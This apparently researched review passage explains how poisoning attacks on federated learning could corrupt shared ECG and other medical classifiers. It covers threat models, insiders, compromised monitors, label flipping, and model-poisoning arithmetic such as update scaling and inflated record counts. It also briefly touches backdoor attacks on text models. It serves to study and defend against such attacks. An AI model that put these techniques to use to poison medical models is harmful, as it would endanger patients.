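# Poisoning attacks on federated learning for ECG and other medical classifiers

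## How do hospitals train a shared ECG classifier without pooling their records?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Software that classifies ECGs is trained on large collections of recordings labelled by doctors, and a single hospital often has too few, especially for uncommon disorders. Privacy rules and cost make it hard to pool records from many hospitals. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own records. Each participant, or site, trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists accuracy and wider applicability as benefits, and operational complexity, some privacy risk and unexpected imbalances in model performance as drawbacks.

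### What the classifier reads and reports

Electrodes on the skin pick up small voltage changes as the heart muscle activates and recovers. A normal beat leaves three marks on the trace, and *Fusion of Personalized Federated Learning (PFL) with Differential Privacy (DP) Learning* matches each to an event in the heart. The P wave appears when the atria, the upper chambers, activate. The QRS complex, usually a sharp spike, appears when the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, activate, and the T wave appears when they recover. A standard hospital ECG records twelve views of this activity, called leads, for about ten seconds. A wearable sensor often records a single lead, but for hours or days.

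A classifier takes the trace as a string of numbers and returns a score for each label it has learned. Some classifiers label single beats, usually with five classes: normal, supraventricular (an abnormal beat that starts above the ventricles), ventricular (one that starts in them), fusion (a beat in which a normal and a ventricular impulse overlap), and unknown. Others give a diagnosis for a whole recording. The standard example is atrial fibrillation, in which the atria fire chaotically, the P waves disappear and the gaps between beats become irregular. A single beat can't show irregular gaps, so the two kinds of classifier perform different tasks, even where papers call both "arrhythmia detection".

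Two public datasets dominate the research. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, with a label on every beat. PTB-XL, from Germany, has diagnoses for whole twelve-lead recordings. It contains 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, according to *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (2026).

MIT-BIH results call for caution because the data come from 47 people. If researchers split the beats at random into training and test data, the same patients appear in both, so the test doesn't measure how well the model works on new patients. Elmir, Himeur and Amira (2025) split 26,490 beats this way in *Federated Learning with Gramian Angular Fields for Privacy-Preserving ECG Classification*. They also count two forms of bundle branch block (a delay in the heart's electrical signal) as separate classes, while the usual five-class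 scheme puts such beats under "normal". Two "five-class" accuracies on MIT-BIH may therefore not be comparable.

### Why accuracy hides the rare classes

The abnormal beats and rhythms doctors most want to find are often a small part of the data. *Federated Learning for Early Cardiac Anomaly Prediction in Cross-Silo IoMT Environments*, by Georgiades, Christodoulou and colleagues, uses MIT-BIH, PTB-XL and a Chinese collection called Chapman-Shaoxing. In Chapman-Shaoxing, 1,091 of 45,152 recordings are labeled as having premature ventricular contractions, which are early beats from the ventricles, so a program that never reported one would be right 97.6% of the time.

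A classifier's overall accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on one type of beat. When Elmir and colleagues trained a model on one machine, it classified 87.3% of all test beats correctly but only 48% of the atrial premature beats. Federated training across three machines raised those figures to 95.2% and 82%, though atrial premature beats remained the class with the lowest accuracy.

For this reason medical studies report several measures. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 beats, 50 of them ventricular:

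| | Classifier reports "ventricular" | Classifier reports something else |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular beat | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Any other beat | 19 false positives | 931 true negatives |

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier detects: 40/50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears: 931/950, or 98%.
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of its alarms that are right: 40/59, or 68%.
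- F1 combines precision and recall, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 73%.
- G-mean is the square root of sensitivity times specificity: 89%.

Accuracy here is 97.1%. If the classifier missed another 20 ventricular beats, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 40%, but accuracy would fall only to 95.1%. Positive predictive value can also mislead, because it depends on how common the condition is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 5 ventricular beats in every 1,000, about one alarm in six would be right.

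With more than two classes, researchers compute F1 for each class and then average. A macro average gives every class equal weight. A micro average pools all the decisions, so the common classes dominate it and a failure on a rare class can go unnoticed.

### One round of training

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Federated training sets them in repeated rounds:

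1. The server sends the current shared model to the sites.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own labelled ECGs, usually making several passes over them. The training program compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error.
3. Each site sends back an update, meaning its changed parameters or the gradients (the directions and sizes of the adjustments). The ECGs stay where they are.
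4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

The number of training rounds varies widely between studies. Elmir and colleagues ran ten rounds, with ten passes over the data in each. *Bant* (2025), a study of defences against sites that send bad updates, used 150 rounds for its ECG model. Georgiades and colleagues simulated a single round and then trained the result further on MIT-BIH data, so their experiment is only a weak test of federated learning.

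Step 4 needs a rule for combining, and the standard one is federated averaging (FedAvg), which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016:

W = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the parameters that site k returns, nₖ is the number of training records at that site, n is the total across all sites, and W is the new shared model. The server applies the formula to each parameter separately. For example, if three hospitals have 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 ECGs, the hospitals' weights in the average, nₖ/n, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If local training has moved one parameter to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 at those hospitals, its shared value becomes 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.37.

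Some studies drop the weights. Georgiades and colleagues take a plain mean, which would give 0.33 in the example and gives a small clinic the same say as a large hospital. Neither choice is always better. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a systematic review of 22 studies, include one on heart MRI scans in which equal weights beat the FedAvg baseline, with an AUC of 0.768 against 0.731. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.)

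A model update can reveal something about the records behind it, so engineers add encryption or secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review from September 2026, lists this leakage among the open problems. Project websites sometimes overstate the privacy of federated training. For example, *Linking health data with trust* (2026), from the EU-funded cardiovascular data project CVDLINK, states that model updates "carry no personal information".

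### Hospitals, wearables and uneven data

Federated training is called cross-silo or cross-device depending on who takes part. In cross-silo training, the participants are a few stable institutions with large datasets, and usually all of them join every round. In cross-device training, they are phones, watches or sensors, perhaps thousands of them, each with little data and an unreliable connection, and the server uses whichever devices are available. *Federated Learning for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (2025), a review of 28 studies, places most work on heart signals closer to the cross-device setting and most work on hospital records in the cross-silo setting, although ECGs appear in both.

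A cross-device model can be very small. *Privacy-preserving adaptive arrhythmia monitoring* describes Cardio-FL, an Android app whose model has 5,575 parameters. A chest sensor streams the ECG to a phone, which classifies each beat as normal, supraventricular or ventricular. The phones train and share the 5,524 parameters that represent a beat's shape and timing, while the 51 that assign the label stay fixed. A phone can therefore keep learning from its owner's heartbeats without a cardiologist to label them. Kapsecker and Jonas (2025), in *Cross-device federated unsupervised learning for the detection of anomalies*, also trained without labels, using a random subset of Icentia11k, a public collection of mobile ECG recordings.

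In either setting the sites' data differ from one another. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), or simply uneven. For example, a third of the recordings at a specialist rhythm clinic might show atrial fibrillation, compared with one in a hundred at a screening programme, while a third hospital's machines might filter the signal more heavily. Local training makes the clinic's copy of the model more likely to report atrial fibrillation and the screening programme's copy less likely, while the third hospital's copy adapts to smoother traces. The average of the three copies may not suit any of the sites. Differences in equipment are visible in plots by Georgiades and colleagues, where premature ventricular beats from their American, German and Chinese datasets differ in shape, noise and amplitude.

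The harm from uneven data across sites is less clear than the literature tends to suggest. In *Modeling and Analyzing Non-IID Data in Federated Learning based ECG Arrhythmia Detection*, Cantoro, Shumba and colleagues divided public ECG data among four small computers. Accuracy barely fell, from 90.4% with even data to 90.2% with their most uneven split. But they had first removed some of the data to balance the classes, and even their most uneven split was fairly mild, with a Hellinger distance of 0.34, where 0 means identical mixes and 1 means no overlap. Accuracy still fluctuated between rounds, and the slowest site took 66 minutes, compared with 34 for the fastest.

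Other ECG results look worse. The 2025 review *Federated Learning for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* reports that an algorithm called FedGE reached an F1 of 0.70 on uneven data, 75% better than FedAvg, which implies an F1 of about 0.40 for FedAvg. FedCVD, a benchmark with four ECG sites, keeps the data in natural groups instead of splitting one dataset artificially. Li and colleagues report that FedAvg got a micro F1 of 67.9% on this benchmark, while FedProx, a variant meant for uneven data, got 68.8%. That gap is well inside the variation between runs. FedAvg seems to fall further below its headline accuracies as the division of data becomes harder and more natural.

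### Simulated hospitals and real ones

In most federated ECG research, one research group splits a public dataset into simulated hospitals on its own computers. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) splits PTB-XL among ten simulated hospitals and finds that federated training matches or beats training on the pooled data, with an AUC of 0.782 for one of its models. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (October 2026) also divides PTB-XL among simulated institutions and encrypts the updates. These simulations can show that an algorithm runs and roughly how much accuracy it loses, but not how well it would work across hospitals with different machines, coding habits and network rules.

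*Bant* uses private twelve-lead ECGs from five hospitals, with between 10,000 and 20,000 records each, and its model is trained to detect four abnormalities, including atrial fibrillation. The paper treats each hospital's data as one site, so the differences between sites are real. However, the experiment appears to be a simulation on collected data rather than a live network between the hospitals.

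Li and colleagues' tables list 22 studies from a search that ran from January 2022 to December 2025. Five used ECGs, and only one of those five drew on a cohort from named hospitals. In that study, Goto and colleagues trained models to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, with data from hospitals in the United States and Japan. On patients from outside the training sites, models from single hospitals scored an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. The federated model scored 0.90 to 0.96 across sites. In a test population where 0.5% had the disease, screening by ECG and then by ultrasound found 84% of cases, compared with 59% for human experts. This study is the best evidence that federated ECG training can work between real institutions, but it concerns a structural disease, not an arrhythmia.

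Federated learning is somewhat better documented outside ECGs. Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2024), in *Real World Federated Learning with a Knowledge Distilled Transformer*, trained a model on heart CT scans from eight hospitals in a German research network. *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) joined two population studies that differed in size and follow-up, and predictions improved in both. Federation does not always improve performance, though. In a Korean study of emergency patients that Li and colleagues tabulate, the local model had an AUC of 0.910 and the federated one 0.896.

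DataTools4Heart is the most visible live project of this kind in European cardiology. *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*, published in the trade publication ICT&health in September 2026, reported that seven hospitals in seven countries were testing the platform on real clinical data. An earlier release from the European Society of Cardiology had named eight hospitals and expected the first clinical analysis by mid-2025. Much of the effort has gone into handling missing values, inconsistent codes and free-text notes in several languages, which are absent from simulations on clean public data. The project's coordinator, Karim Lekadir, called running on real hospital data "the step that turns an architecture into a usable platform". The reported work concerns hospital records in general, and ICT&health does not list an ECG classifier among the tools.

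CVDLINK's published work is at an earlier stage, and neither of its two articles includes results from a trained model. Its hospitals keep their data on their own servers. CVDLINK's *Building trustworthy AI for cardiovascular health* (2026) outlines the hospitals' joint agreement on who is responsible for what.

It is hard to establish whether any ECG product in routine use was trained with federated learning. A search for a cleared product trained this way found none, but this is weak evidence because manufacturers do not have to publicize their training methods. In July 2025 the US regulator, the FDA, cleared software from Anumana that looks for a weakly pumping heart in a twelve-lead ECG. The public database entry gives the device type and decision date but has no field for the training method. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a paper from November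 2026, describes transparency about the training data of cleared AI devices as limited in general. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a September 2026 review, still says federated learning "may provide another pathway" for development, which suggests that it is not yet an established way to make these products.

Because the records never leave the sites, the server cannot inspect the ECGs and labels behind an update. A malicious or compromised site can exploit this by mislabelling its data or altering its update, and averaging then carries the resulting errors into the model that every other site receives.

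## Who could poison the training, and how realistic are the assumed attackers?

Researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by these three properties. A reported success rate means little unless the reader knows which attacker the experiment assumed, because an attack that works only if half the hospitals cooperate is much less worrying than one a single technician could carry out.

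### Goal, knowledge and capability

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) apply this scheme to federated learning in *Back to the Drawing Board*. An untargeted attacker wants to make the shared model worse overall. A targeted attacker wants a specific error, such as ventricular beats reported as normal. A backdoor makes the model err only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Shejwalkar and colleagues worry most about untargeted attacks on commercial systems, because a small loss of accuracy is hard to notice. If a model could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 80%, its owners may believe 80% is the best available. A hospital can partly check for this by comparing the shared model with one trained on its own records.

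A technician can poison the training by mislabeling ECGs, without knowing anything about the model. Someone who controls a site's training computer can see all the model's parameters whenever the server sends a copy. Neither can see other hospitals' records, but the site's own records give a fair idea of what an honest update looks like.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes records or labels, and the site's ordinary software then computes the update. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. Model poisoning is more powerful because the attacker can set the update to any values, whereas poisoned records can produce only updates that could result from training on some set of ECGs, but it requires deeper access to the site's computers. Either kind of attacker may act once, before training begins, or adapt in every round.

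Shejwalkar and colleagues combine these options into eight possible attackers and consider two of them realistic. One corrupts a site's data once, without seeing the model. The other breaks into the training software, sees the model and adjusts the poisoned update each round. They rule out an attacker who sees the model but changes only the data, arguing that this attacker would poison the update instead because that attack is stronger. That may be wrong for a hospital, where an employee might leave the software alone because tampering with it is easier to trace than changing data.

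### Who might attack a medical federation

| Attacker | Controls | Might gain | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest hospital | Its records, labels, training software and updates | An edge over competitors, or a model it did not help to train | See other hospitals' records |
| Insider | The records or labels that the job gives access to | Money, revenge, harm to a chosen group of patients | Usually, change the training software or the update |
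| Intruder in a hospital network | Whatever the stolen account can reach, possibly the training computer | Ransom, sabotage, influence for a state or company | Count on keeping access throughout training |
| Labelling or software supplier | Labels or code at every hospital it serves | A commercial advantage | Reach hospitals that use other suppliers |
| Compromised wearable or monitor | Its signal, and its update if it trains a model | Very little, unless the attacker has many | Choose the rounds it takes part in |
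| Fake sites | Invented data and updates under several names | A larger share of the average | Join a federation that verifies its members |
| Server | The combining rule and the model that every site receives | Full control of the model | Read the hospitals' records directly |

The mildest form of dishonesty is free-riding, in which a site takes the shared model without doing its part of the training. *PoCQ* (2026), a paper on healthcare federations without a central server, describes free-riders in competing institutions who upload random or repeated parameters to simulate training. Such a site may not intend to damage the model, but random parameters can still do so. The effect is larger in small federations, according to the *Detailed report on vulnerabilities of existing approaches to an array of attacks* (2024) from REMINDER, a European research project. *PoCQ* also notes that where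 members vote on one another's updates, colluding members can vote down an honest hospital's updates. A hospital that wants to do serious harm has a reason to hold back, because its own doctors also receive the damaged model unless it secretly keeps a clean one.

Insiders have the easiest access. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) includes radiology technicians, records staff and data analysts among those who could add poisoned data through their ordinary work. How much data they could poison depends on their job. A technician who handles 300 of a hospital's 15,000 ECGs controls 2% of that hospital's data, and 0.4% of the data in a federation of five such hospitals. The analyst who runs the export program could relabel all 15,000. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in medical language models, ranks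 insiders as the threat with the greatest operational impact, but its example is a clinician who accidentally exposes patient records, so the ranking isn't evidence that staff poison models.

Among outsiders, *SoK* lists corporate and state-linked actors who inject malicious updates to bias shared clinical models. Money is a weaker motive, since a damaged ECG classifier has no obvious buyer. Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that criminals who control many phones could use them for credential theft, fraud or ransomware instead, and criminals inside a hospital network have the same options.

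Suppliers are a particular concern because one supplier can compromise several sites, while attackers are usually assumed to control only one. If three of five hospitals use the same ECG management software, a malicious update reaches most of the sites, and any defence that relies on an honest majority fails.

A single wearable has little influence on a model that thousands of them train. The data or updates an attacker can corrupt through it also depend on the system's design. In Cardio-FL, the Android app described earlier, the phones train without labels, so label flipping would achieve nothing, but a compromised phone could still feed in false signals or send a false update. A bedside monitor usually only supplies recordings to its hospital, so an attacker who took one over would be poisoning data at a single site.

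Researchers call the use of fake sites a Sybil attack. An attacker who adds five fake phones to a federation of five real ones controls half the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave this attack out because they think an operator with this problem should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. Hospital federations sign agreements with named members, so a fake hospital seems far-fetched, and an app that anyone can download is a more likely target.

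Most poisoning research assumes an honest server. A malicious server can replace the shared model with any other, and robust aggregation offers no protection when the attacker runs it. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that someone able to corrupt a tenth or more of all phones, such as an insider at the app's maker, would probably control the server as well. Most papers' threat models therefore exclude the most capable attackers.

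### Honest mistakes that look like attacks

Hospitals can also send bad updates by accident. If a nurse swaps the two arm electrodes, lead I of the ECG comes out upside down. If one hospital stores voltages in microvolts and the others use millivolts, its beats look a thousand times too large. An export program that translates diagnosis codes wrongly might label every recording of atrial flutter as normal. The occasional swapped electrode adds a little noise, but the coding error produces the same training data as an attack that deliberately flips those labels.

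Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that, for detection, deliberate untargeted poisoning and a malfunction are the same thing. The term "Byzantine site" covers both. An engineer would normally check the records to tell which had occurred, but in federated learning neither the server nor the developers can see them, as *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) points out. Uneven data makes the problem worse. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, warns that attackers can exploit the ordinary skew between sites. An update from a specialist rhythm clinic may look as odd as one from a hospital with a coding error.

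The cause matters once someone has noticed the problem, because a hospital will probably fix a coding error when told about it, while an attacker will try to evade the check that caught them.

### The case that research overstates the danger

Medical papers often state that a few malicious sites can do serious damage. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, for example, says that even a small fraction of malicious sites can severely compromise a model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, think much of the research behind such statements assumes too many attackers, taking part too often. Earlier experiments commonly made 20% to 50% of sites malicious, or put a fixed number of attackers in every round. In cross-device training, the server picks a small random sample of devices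 for each round, so most attackers are absent from most rounds.

Their example has 100 sites, of which the server draws 10 per round. Suppose an attacker wants a 99% chance of having at least four compromised sites in a round. If a share p of all sites is compromised and each draw is independent, the chance is

P(at least 4) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of 10. With p = 0.70 the result is 98.9%, and with p = 0.71 it is 99.1%, so the attacker needs 71 of the 100 sites. A real server would not draw the same site twice in one round. With that correction 69 sites are enough, which hardly changes the point.

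The same calculation without repeat draws also shows what smaller groups can do:

| Compromised sites out of 100 | Rounds with at least one attacker | Rounds with at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 69 | almost 100% | 99.1% |

An attack that needs four compromised sites in the same round is therefore hard to sustain. Ten compromised sites could still sustain an attack that needs only one, because at least one of them would take part in two rounds out of three.

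Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation about persistence. The chance that the server draws a given site in five particular consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, which they call "almost impossible". That is right for a lone attacker, but with ten compromised sites, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

They then measured how much realistic conditions weaken backdoor attacks. They trained models on six datasets of images, text and tables. There were 100 sites, between 1% and 10% of them malicious, and the server drew 10 for each round. In the "ideal" runs, sites generally had similar data and reliable equipment. In the "practical" runs, the data were uneven, and some devices were slow or lost their connection. The server used FedAvg with no defence. Because a backdoor can work in one round and fade in the next, they averaged the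 attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds.

Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under ideal conditions, but the results varied much more under practical conditions. The medical dataset, Texas100, has 67,330 discharge records from Texas hospitals, which the model sorts into 100 classes. Three of the four attacks on it did poorly, but the fourth, EdgeCase, kept working whatever the share of malicious sites, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On a set of shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which the operators would surely notice. Several attacks still succeeded often on both text datasets and one of the image datasets.

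Realistic participation makes attacks less reliable, but one still worked on the study's only medical dataset. EdgeCase targets unusual inputs that rarely appear in training or test data. This is a concern for ECG classifiers because the beats that matter most are often rare. The study did not use ECGs, and the paper omits its results for untargeted attacks.

Chen and colleagues also compare 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. Eleven have no explicit defence against poisoning, which the researchers attribute to the complexity, extra computation and extra infrastructure that defences involve. An attacker on those platforms would face a defence only if the operator had added one. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and an academic project called Flower, offer robust aggregation rules such as Krum. All 14 include at least one privacy technique. The comparison omits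 NVIDIA FLARE, which is common in medical imaging research, so it is a poor guide to what hospitals use.

Shejwalkar and colleagues had made a similar case five years earlier, for much larger systems. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so assuming that 25% of participants are malicious implies an attacker who controls 250 million phones. They put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, attacks of that size with plain averaging lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% for data poisoning and 82.9% for model poisoning. Simple defences, such as a cap on the size of each update, kept the loss to about one percentage point or less. However, the paper gives two different figures for the loss from 0.01% model poisoning on a handwriting dataset, ten points in the introduction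 and about two in the results section.

### Five hospitals instead of a hundred phones

The argument that random selection keeps an attacker out of most rounds fails for a typical hospital federation, such as *Bant*'s five hospitals or DataTools4Heart's seven, because all the sites usually join every round. One compromised hospital among five would then take part in every round, with about 20% of the weight if the hospitals are of similar size. In Chen and colleagues' example, a lone attacker has about 10% of the weight in one round out of ten, or 1% on average. Over the 150 rounds *Bant* used for its ECG model, that attacker would take part about 15 times, compared with 150 times for the compromised hospital.

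Under FedAvg, a hospital's exact weight depends on its share of the records. Within *Bant*'s range of hospital sizes, an attacker with 20,000 records among four hospitals with 10,000 each would have a third of the weight, and an attacker with 10,000 among four hospitals with 20,000 each would have a ninth. Sites usually report their own record counts, so a dishonest hospital could also exaggerate its count. If all five had 10,000 records but one reported 40,000, its weight would rise from 20% to 50%.

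In a federation of five hospitals, one malicious hospital makes up 20% of the participants, a share that would be far too high to assume for a keyboard app. The experiments that Chen and colleagues criticize as unrealistic for phones may therefore be about right for cardiology, at least in the share of attackers they assume.

Shejwalkar and colleagues recognize that all sites join every round in cross-silo training, but they dismiss model poisoning there because they think an attacker could not get in. Professionals maintain the members' software, and contracts bind the members. A hospital that cheated would risk breaching its contract, and anyone who hacked a hospital would risk prosecution. An intruder would also have to stay in the system for a long time, because model poisoning has to continue throughout training. By contrast, they describe large data breaches as short-lived and able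 only to steal information.

The experiment in this setting therefore tested only data poisoning. It had 50 institutions, and the attackers were a small share of the patients or customers who supply data to them. Poisoning had no effect, even with plain averaging and even when the attackers all belonged to a few institutions. But one institution out of 50 has about 2% of the weight, a tenth of what it would have in a group of five. The bad data also came only from outsiders, so the test doesn't cover a hospital analyst whose export program mislabels every ventricular beat.

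The contract argument is persuasive when the attacker is a dishonest hospital, which could lose its licence and reputation. It is weaker for an insider who doesn't expect to be caught, and it doesn't apply to an intruder, who has signed no contract. The argument that intruders are unlikely depends instead on the claim that hospital systems are hard to enter and hard to stay in.

### Can attackers get in, and has anyone done it?

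Hospital ransomware attacks are hard to reconcile with that claim. According to the independent review by PwC (2021), the intruders who attacked Ireland's public health service, the HSE, in 2021 were inside its network for eight weeks before they encrypted its systems. That is long enough for many training runs, and ransomware attackers alter a hospital's systems as well as steal from them. However, the HSE attackers wanted a ransom, and there is no sign that they were interested in training data.

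Attackers could also get in through medical devices. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that records ECGs and other vital signs. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that all three versions of the monitor's software that the agency analysed could fetch files from a fixed internet address and run them. The monitor doesn't verify the files, lets them overwrite its software and keeps no record of what changed. It also sends patient data to the same address, which belongs to a university, not the manufacturer. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* warns that an attacker could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a shared network at once.

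The security firm Claroty disputes the word "backdoor" and attributes the weakness to insecure design rather than malicious intent, according to SecurityWeek's *Contec Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare*. But Claroty had demonstrated a working attack on the monitor in 2022, so the weakness was real whether or not it was deliberate. No patch existed when the FDA published *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed*, though the American Hospital Association later reported that one had become available.

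Someone who took over such a monitor could presumably alter the ECGs it records, and a hospital might then train a classifier on them. Neither the FDA nor CISA described any tampering with training data. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the flaw, and in February 2025 CISA knew of no public exploitation of it.

Breaking in has probably become cheaper since Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, expects AI to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. Cheap AI agents also weaken Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that an attacker might have to pay a skilled engineering team to keep malicious code working as the training software changes. But cheap agents don't give anyone a motive to attack, and the centre assessed intrusions in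 general, not model poisoning.

A limited search found no documented case of a poisoned clinical federation. Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, promise "documented incidents" in a chapter that covers healthcare, but the abstract names none. Abtahi and colleagues state that their attack scenarios are projections. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because few hospital federations seem to have reached routine use, and a hospital that received a poisoned model might well blame its errors on uneven data or a coding mistake.

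## How does one poisoned contribution change the shared model?

A poisoned update shifts each shared parameter more when the hospital that sent it has more weight and when the value it sends is further from the honest hospitals' values. The value may be wrong because the hospital trained on corrupted records or because the attacker rewrote the update.

### Corrupting the records

Label flipping changes the diagnosis attached to an ECG but not the ECG itself. The hospital's software then trains normally, but towards a wrong answer. Suppose the shared model scores a ventricular beat as 90% "ventricular" and 10% "normal". With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, the correction to each class's raw score is proportional to the gap between the model's prediction and the label. That gap is 0.1 if the label is correct and 0.9 if the attacker has relabelled the beat "normal", in which case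 the correction also goes the other way. The mislabelled beat therefore produces a correction nine times as large as the correctly labelled one would, and this correction grows as the model improves.

Correct labels from the honest hospitals counteract the poisoned ones. If one in five ventricular beats across the federation is labelled "normal", a model that fits the data well will give such beats about an 80% probability of being ventricular and still classify them correctly. In this simplified picture, the classification changes only when more than half the labels for that kind of beat are wrong. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work that found mislabelling largely ineffective in federated training because averaging can dilute it.

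Real classes overlap, however, so the errors start well before the halfway point. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on everyday images. When a fifth of the sites relabelled dogs as cats, the share of dogs the model recognized fell by about 25 percentage points. One site may also hold most of the examples of a rare class. A specialist rhythm clinic with 10% of a federation's records but 60% of its ventricular beats could, by mislabelling those beats, outweigh the correct labels from all the other hospitals.

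The choice of wrong label also matters. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines random label flipping as replacing true labels at random. With five classes, the errors are spread over four wrong labels. Even if 60% of ventricular beats were mislabeled, each wrong label would have only 15% of the beats, while the correct label would have 40%. If the attacker gave all the mislabeled beats the same wrong label, that label would have a 60% majority.

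A one-way flip also makes the model more likely to predict the class that receives the extra examples. Tolpegin and colleagues found that when a tenth of the sites were malicious, recall fell by about six points for the attacked class of photograph and rose by between 1.6 and 3 points for the class named in the false labels. Recall for the other eight classes hardly changed. Raza and colleagues also define label swapping, in which an attacker swaps the labels of selected records from two classes. If equal numbers are swapped, the hospital's total for each diagnosis stays the same, and the model learns to confuse the two classes in both directions.

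Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, look for a more damaging wrong label. Their attacker picks one class of beat, measures how far its beats lie from those in other classes, and relabels them with the class of the farthest beat. The measure is Euclidean distance:

d(x, y) = √ Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the voltages of the two beats at moment i. In a toy example with three moments, a normal beat measures 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 millivolts, an atrial premature beat 0.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and a ventricular beat 0.0, −0.8 and −0.4. The normal beat is 0.14 from the atrial beat and 1.90 from the ventricular beat, so the attacker relabels the normal beat "ventricular".

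Zahir-Ismail and Shukla describe this as replacing a label with its opposite, such as changing "disease" to "no disease". But waveforms that are far apart are not necessarily medical opposites, and two identical beats can also be far apart by this measure if they are recorded slightly out of step. With only two classes, the calculation is unnecessary because there is only one wrong label to choose.

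Zahir-Ismail and Shukla define their "untargeted" attack as random label flipping, but in their experiments the malicious sites gave every beat the same label, that of the class the model recognized best. Such records train the model to report one class for everything, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of random errors. They also assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model, yet they choose which class to attack by checking how well the model classifies each one.

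An attacker can instead corrupt the signals and leave the labels correct. Raza and colleagues call this feature poisoning. The attacker adds noise to the recordings, sometimes together with random label flipping. Noise that hides the P waves, for example, would give the model fewer clear P waves to learn from. If only one class is noisy, the model may learn to associate noise with that class. NIST calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. This would happen if someone took over a bedside monitor and a cardiologist later labelled its recordings.

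NIST also describes subpopulation poisoning, which corrupts examples from one group of cases and needs few poisoned records relative to the group's size. For instance, an attacker could mislabel atrial fibrillation only in patients with pacemakers.

### Rewriting the update

In model poisoning the attacker sets the numbers that the server receives. Take five hospitals of equal size, and let each send the change it wants in one parameter. Four honest hospitals send 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12, which average 0.10. An honest fifth hospital would send something similar. The average of all five depends on what it sends instead:

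| What the fifth hospital does | What it sends | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reverses the sign | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| Reverses the sign and enlarges the change ninefold | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| Adds random noise, here +0.30 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Sends a constant, here 100 | 100 | 20.08 |
| Reverses the sign and claims four times its records | −0.10 | 0.00 |

If the attacker only reverses the sign of its change, the parameter still moves in the right direction, but only 60% as far. An attacker with a minority of the weight who sends changes of ordinary size can slow this step but not reverse it. If the attacker sends −0.90, the parameter moves as far backwards as the honest hospitals would have moved it forwards.

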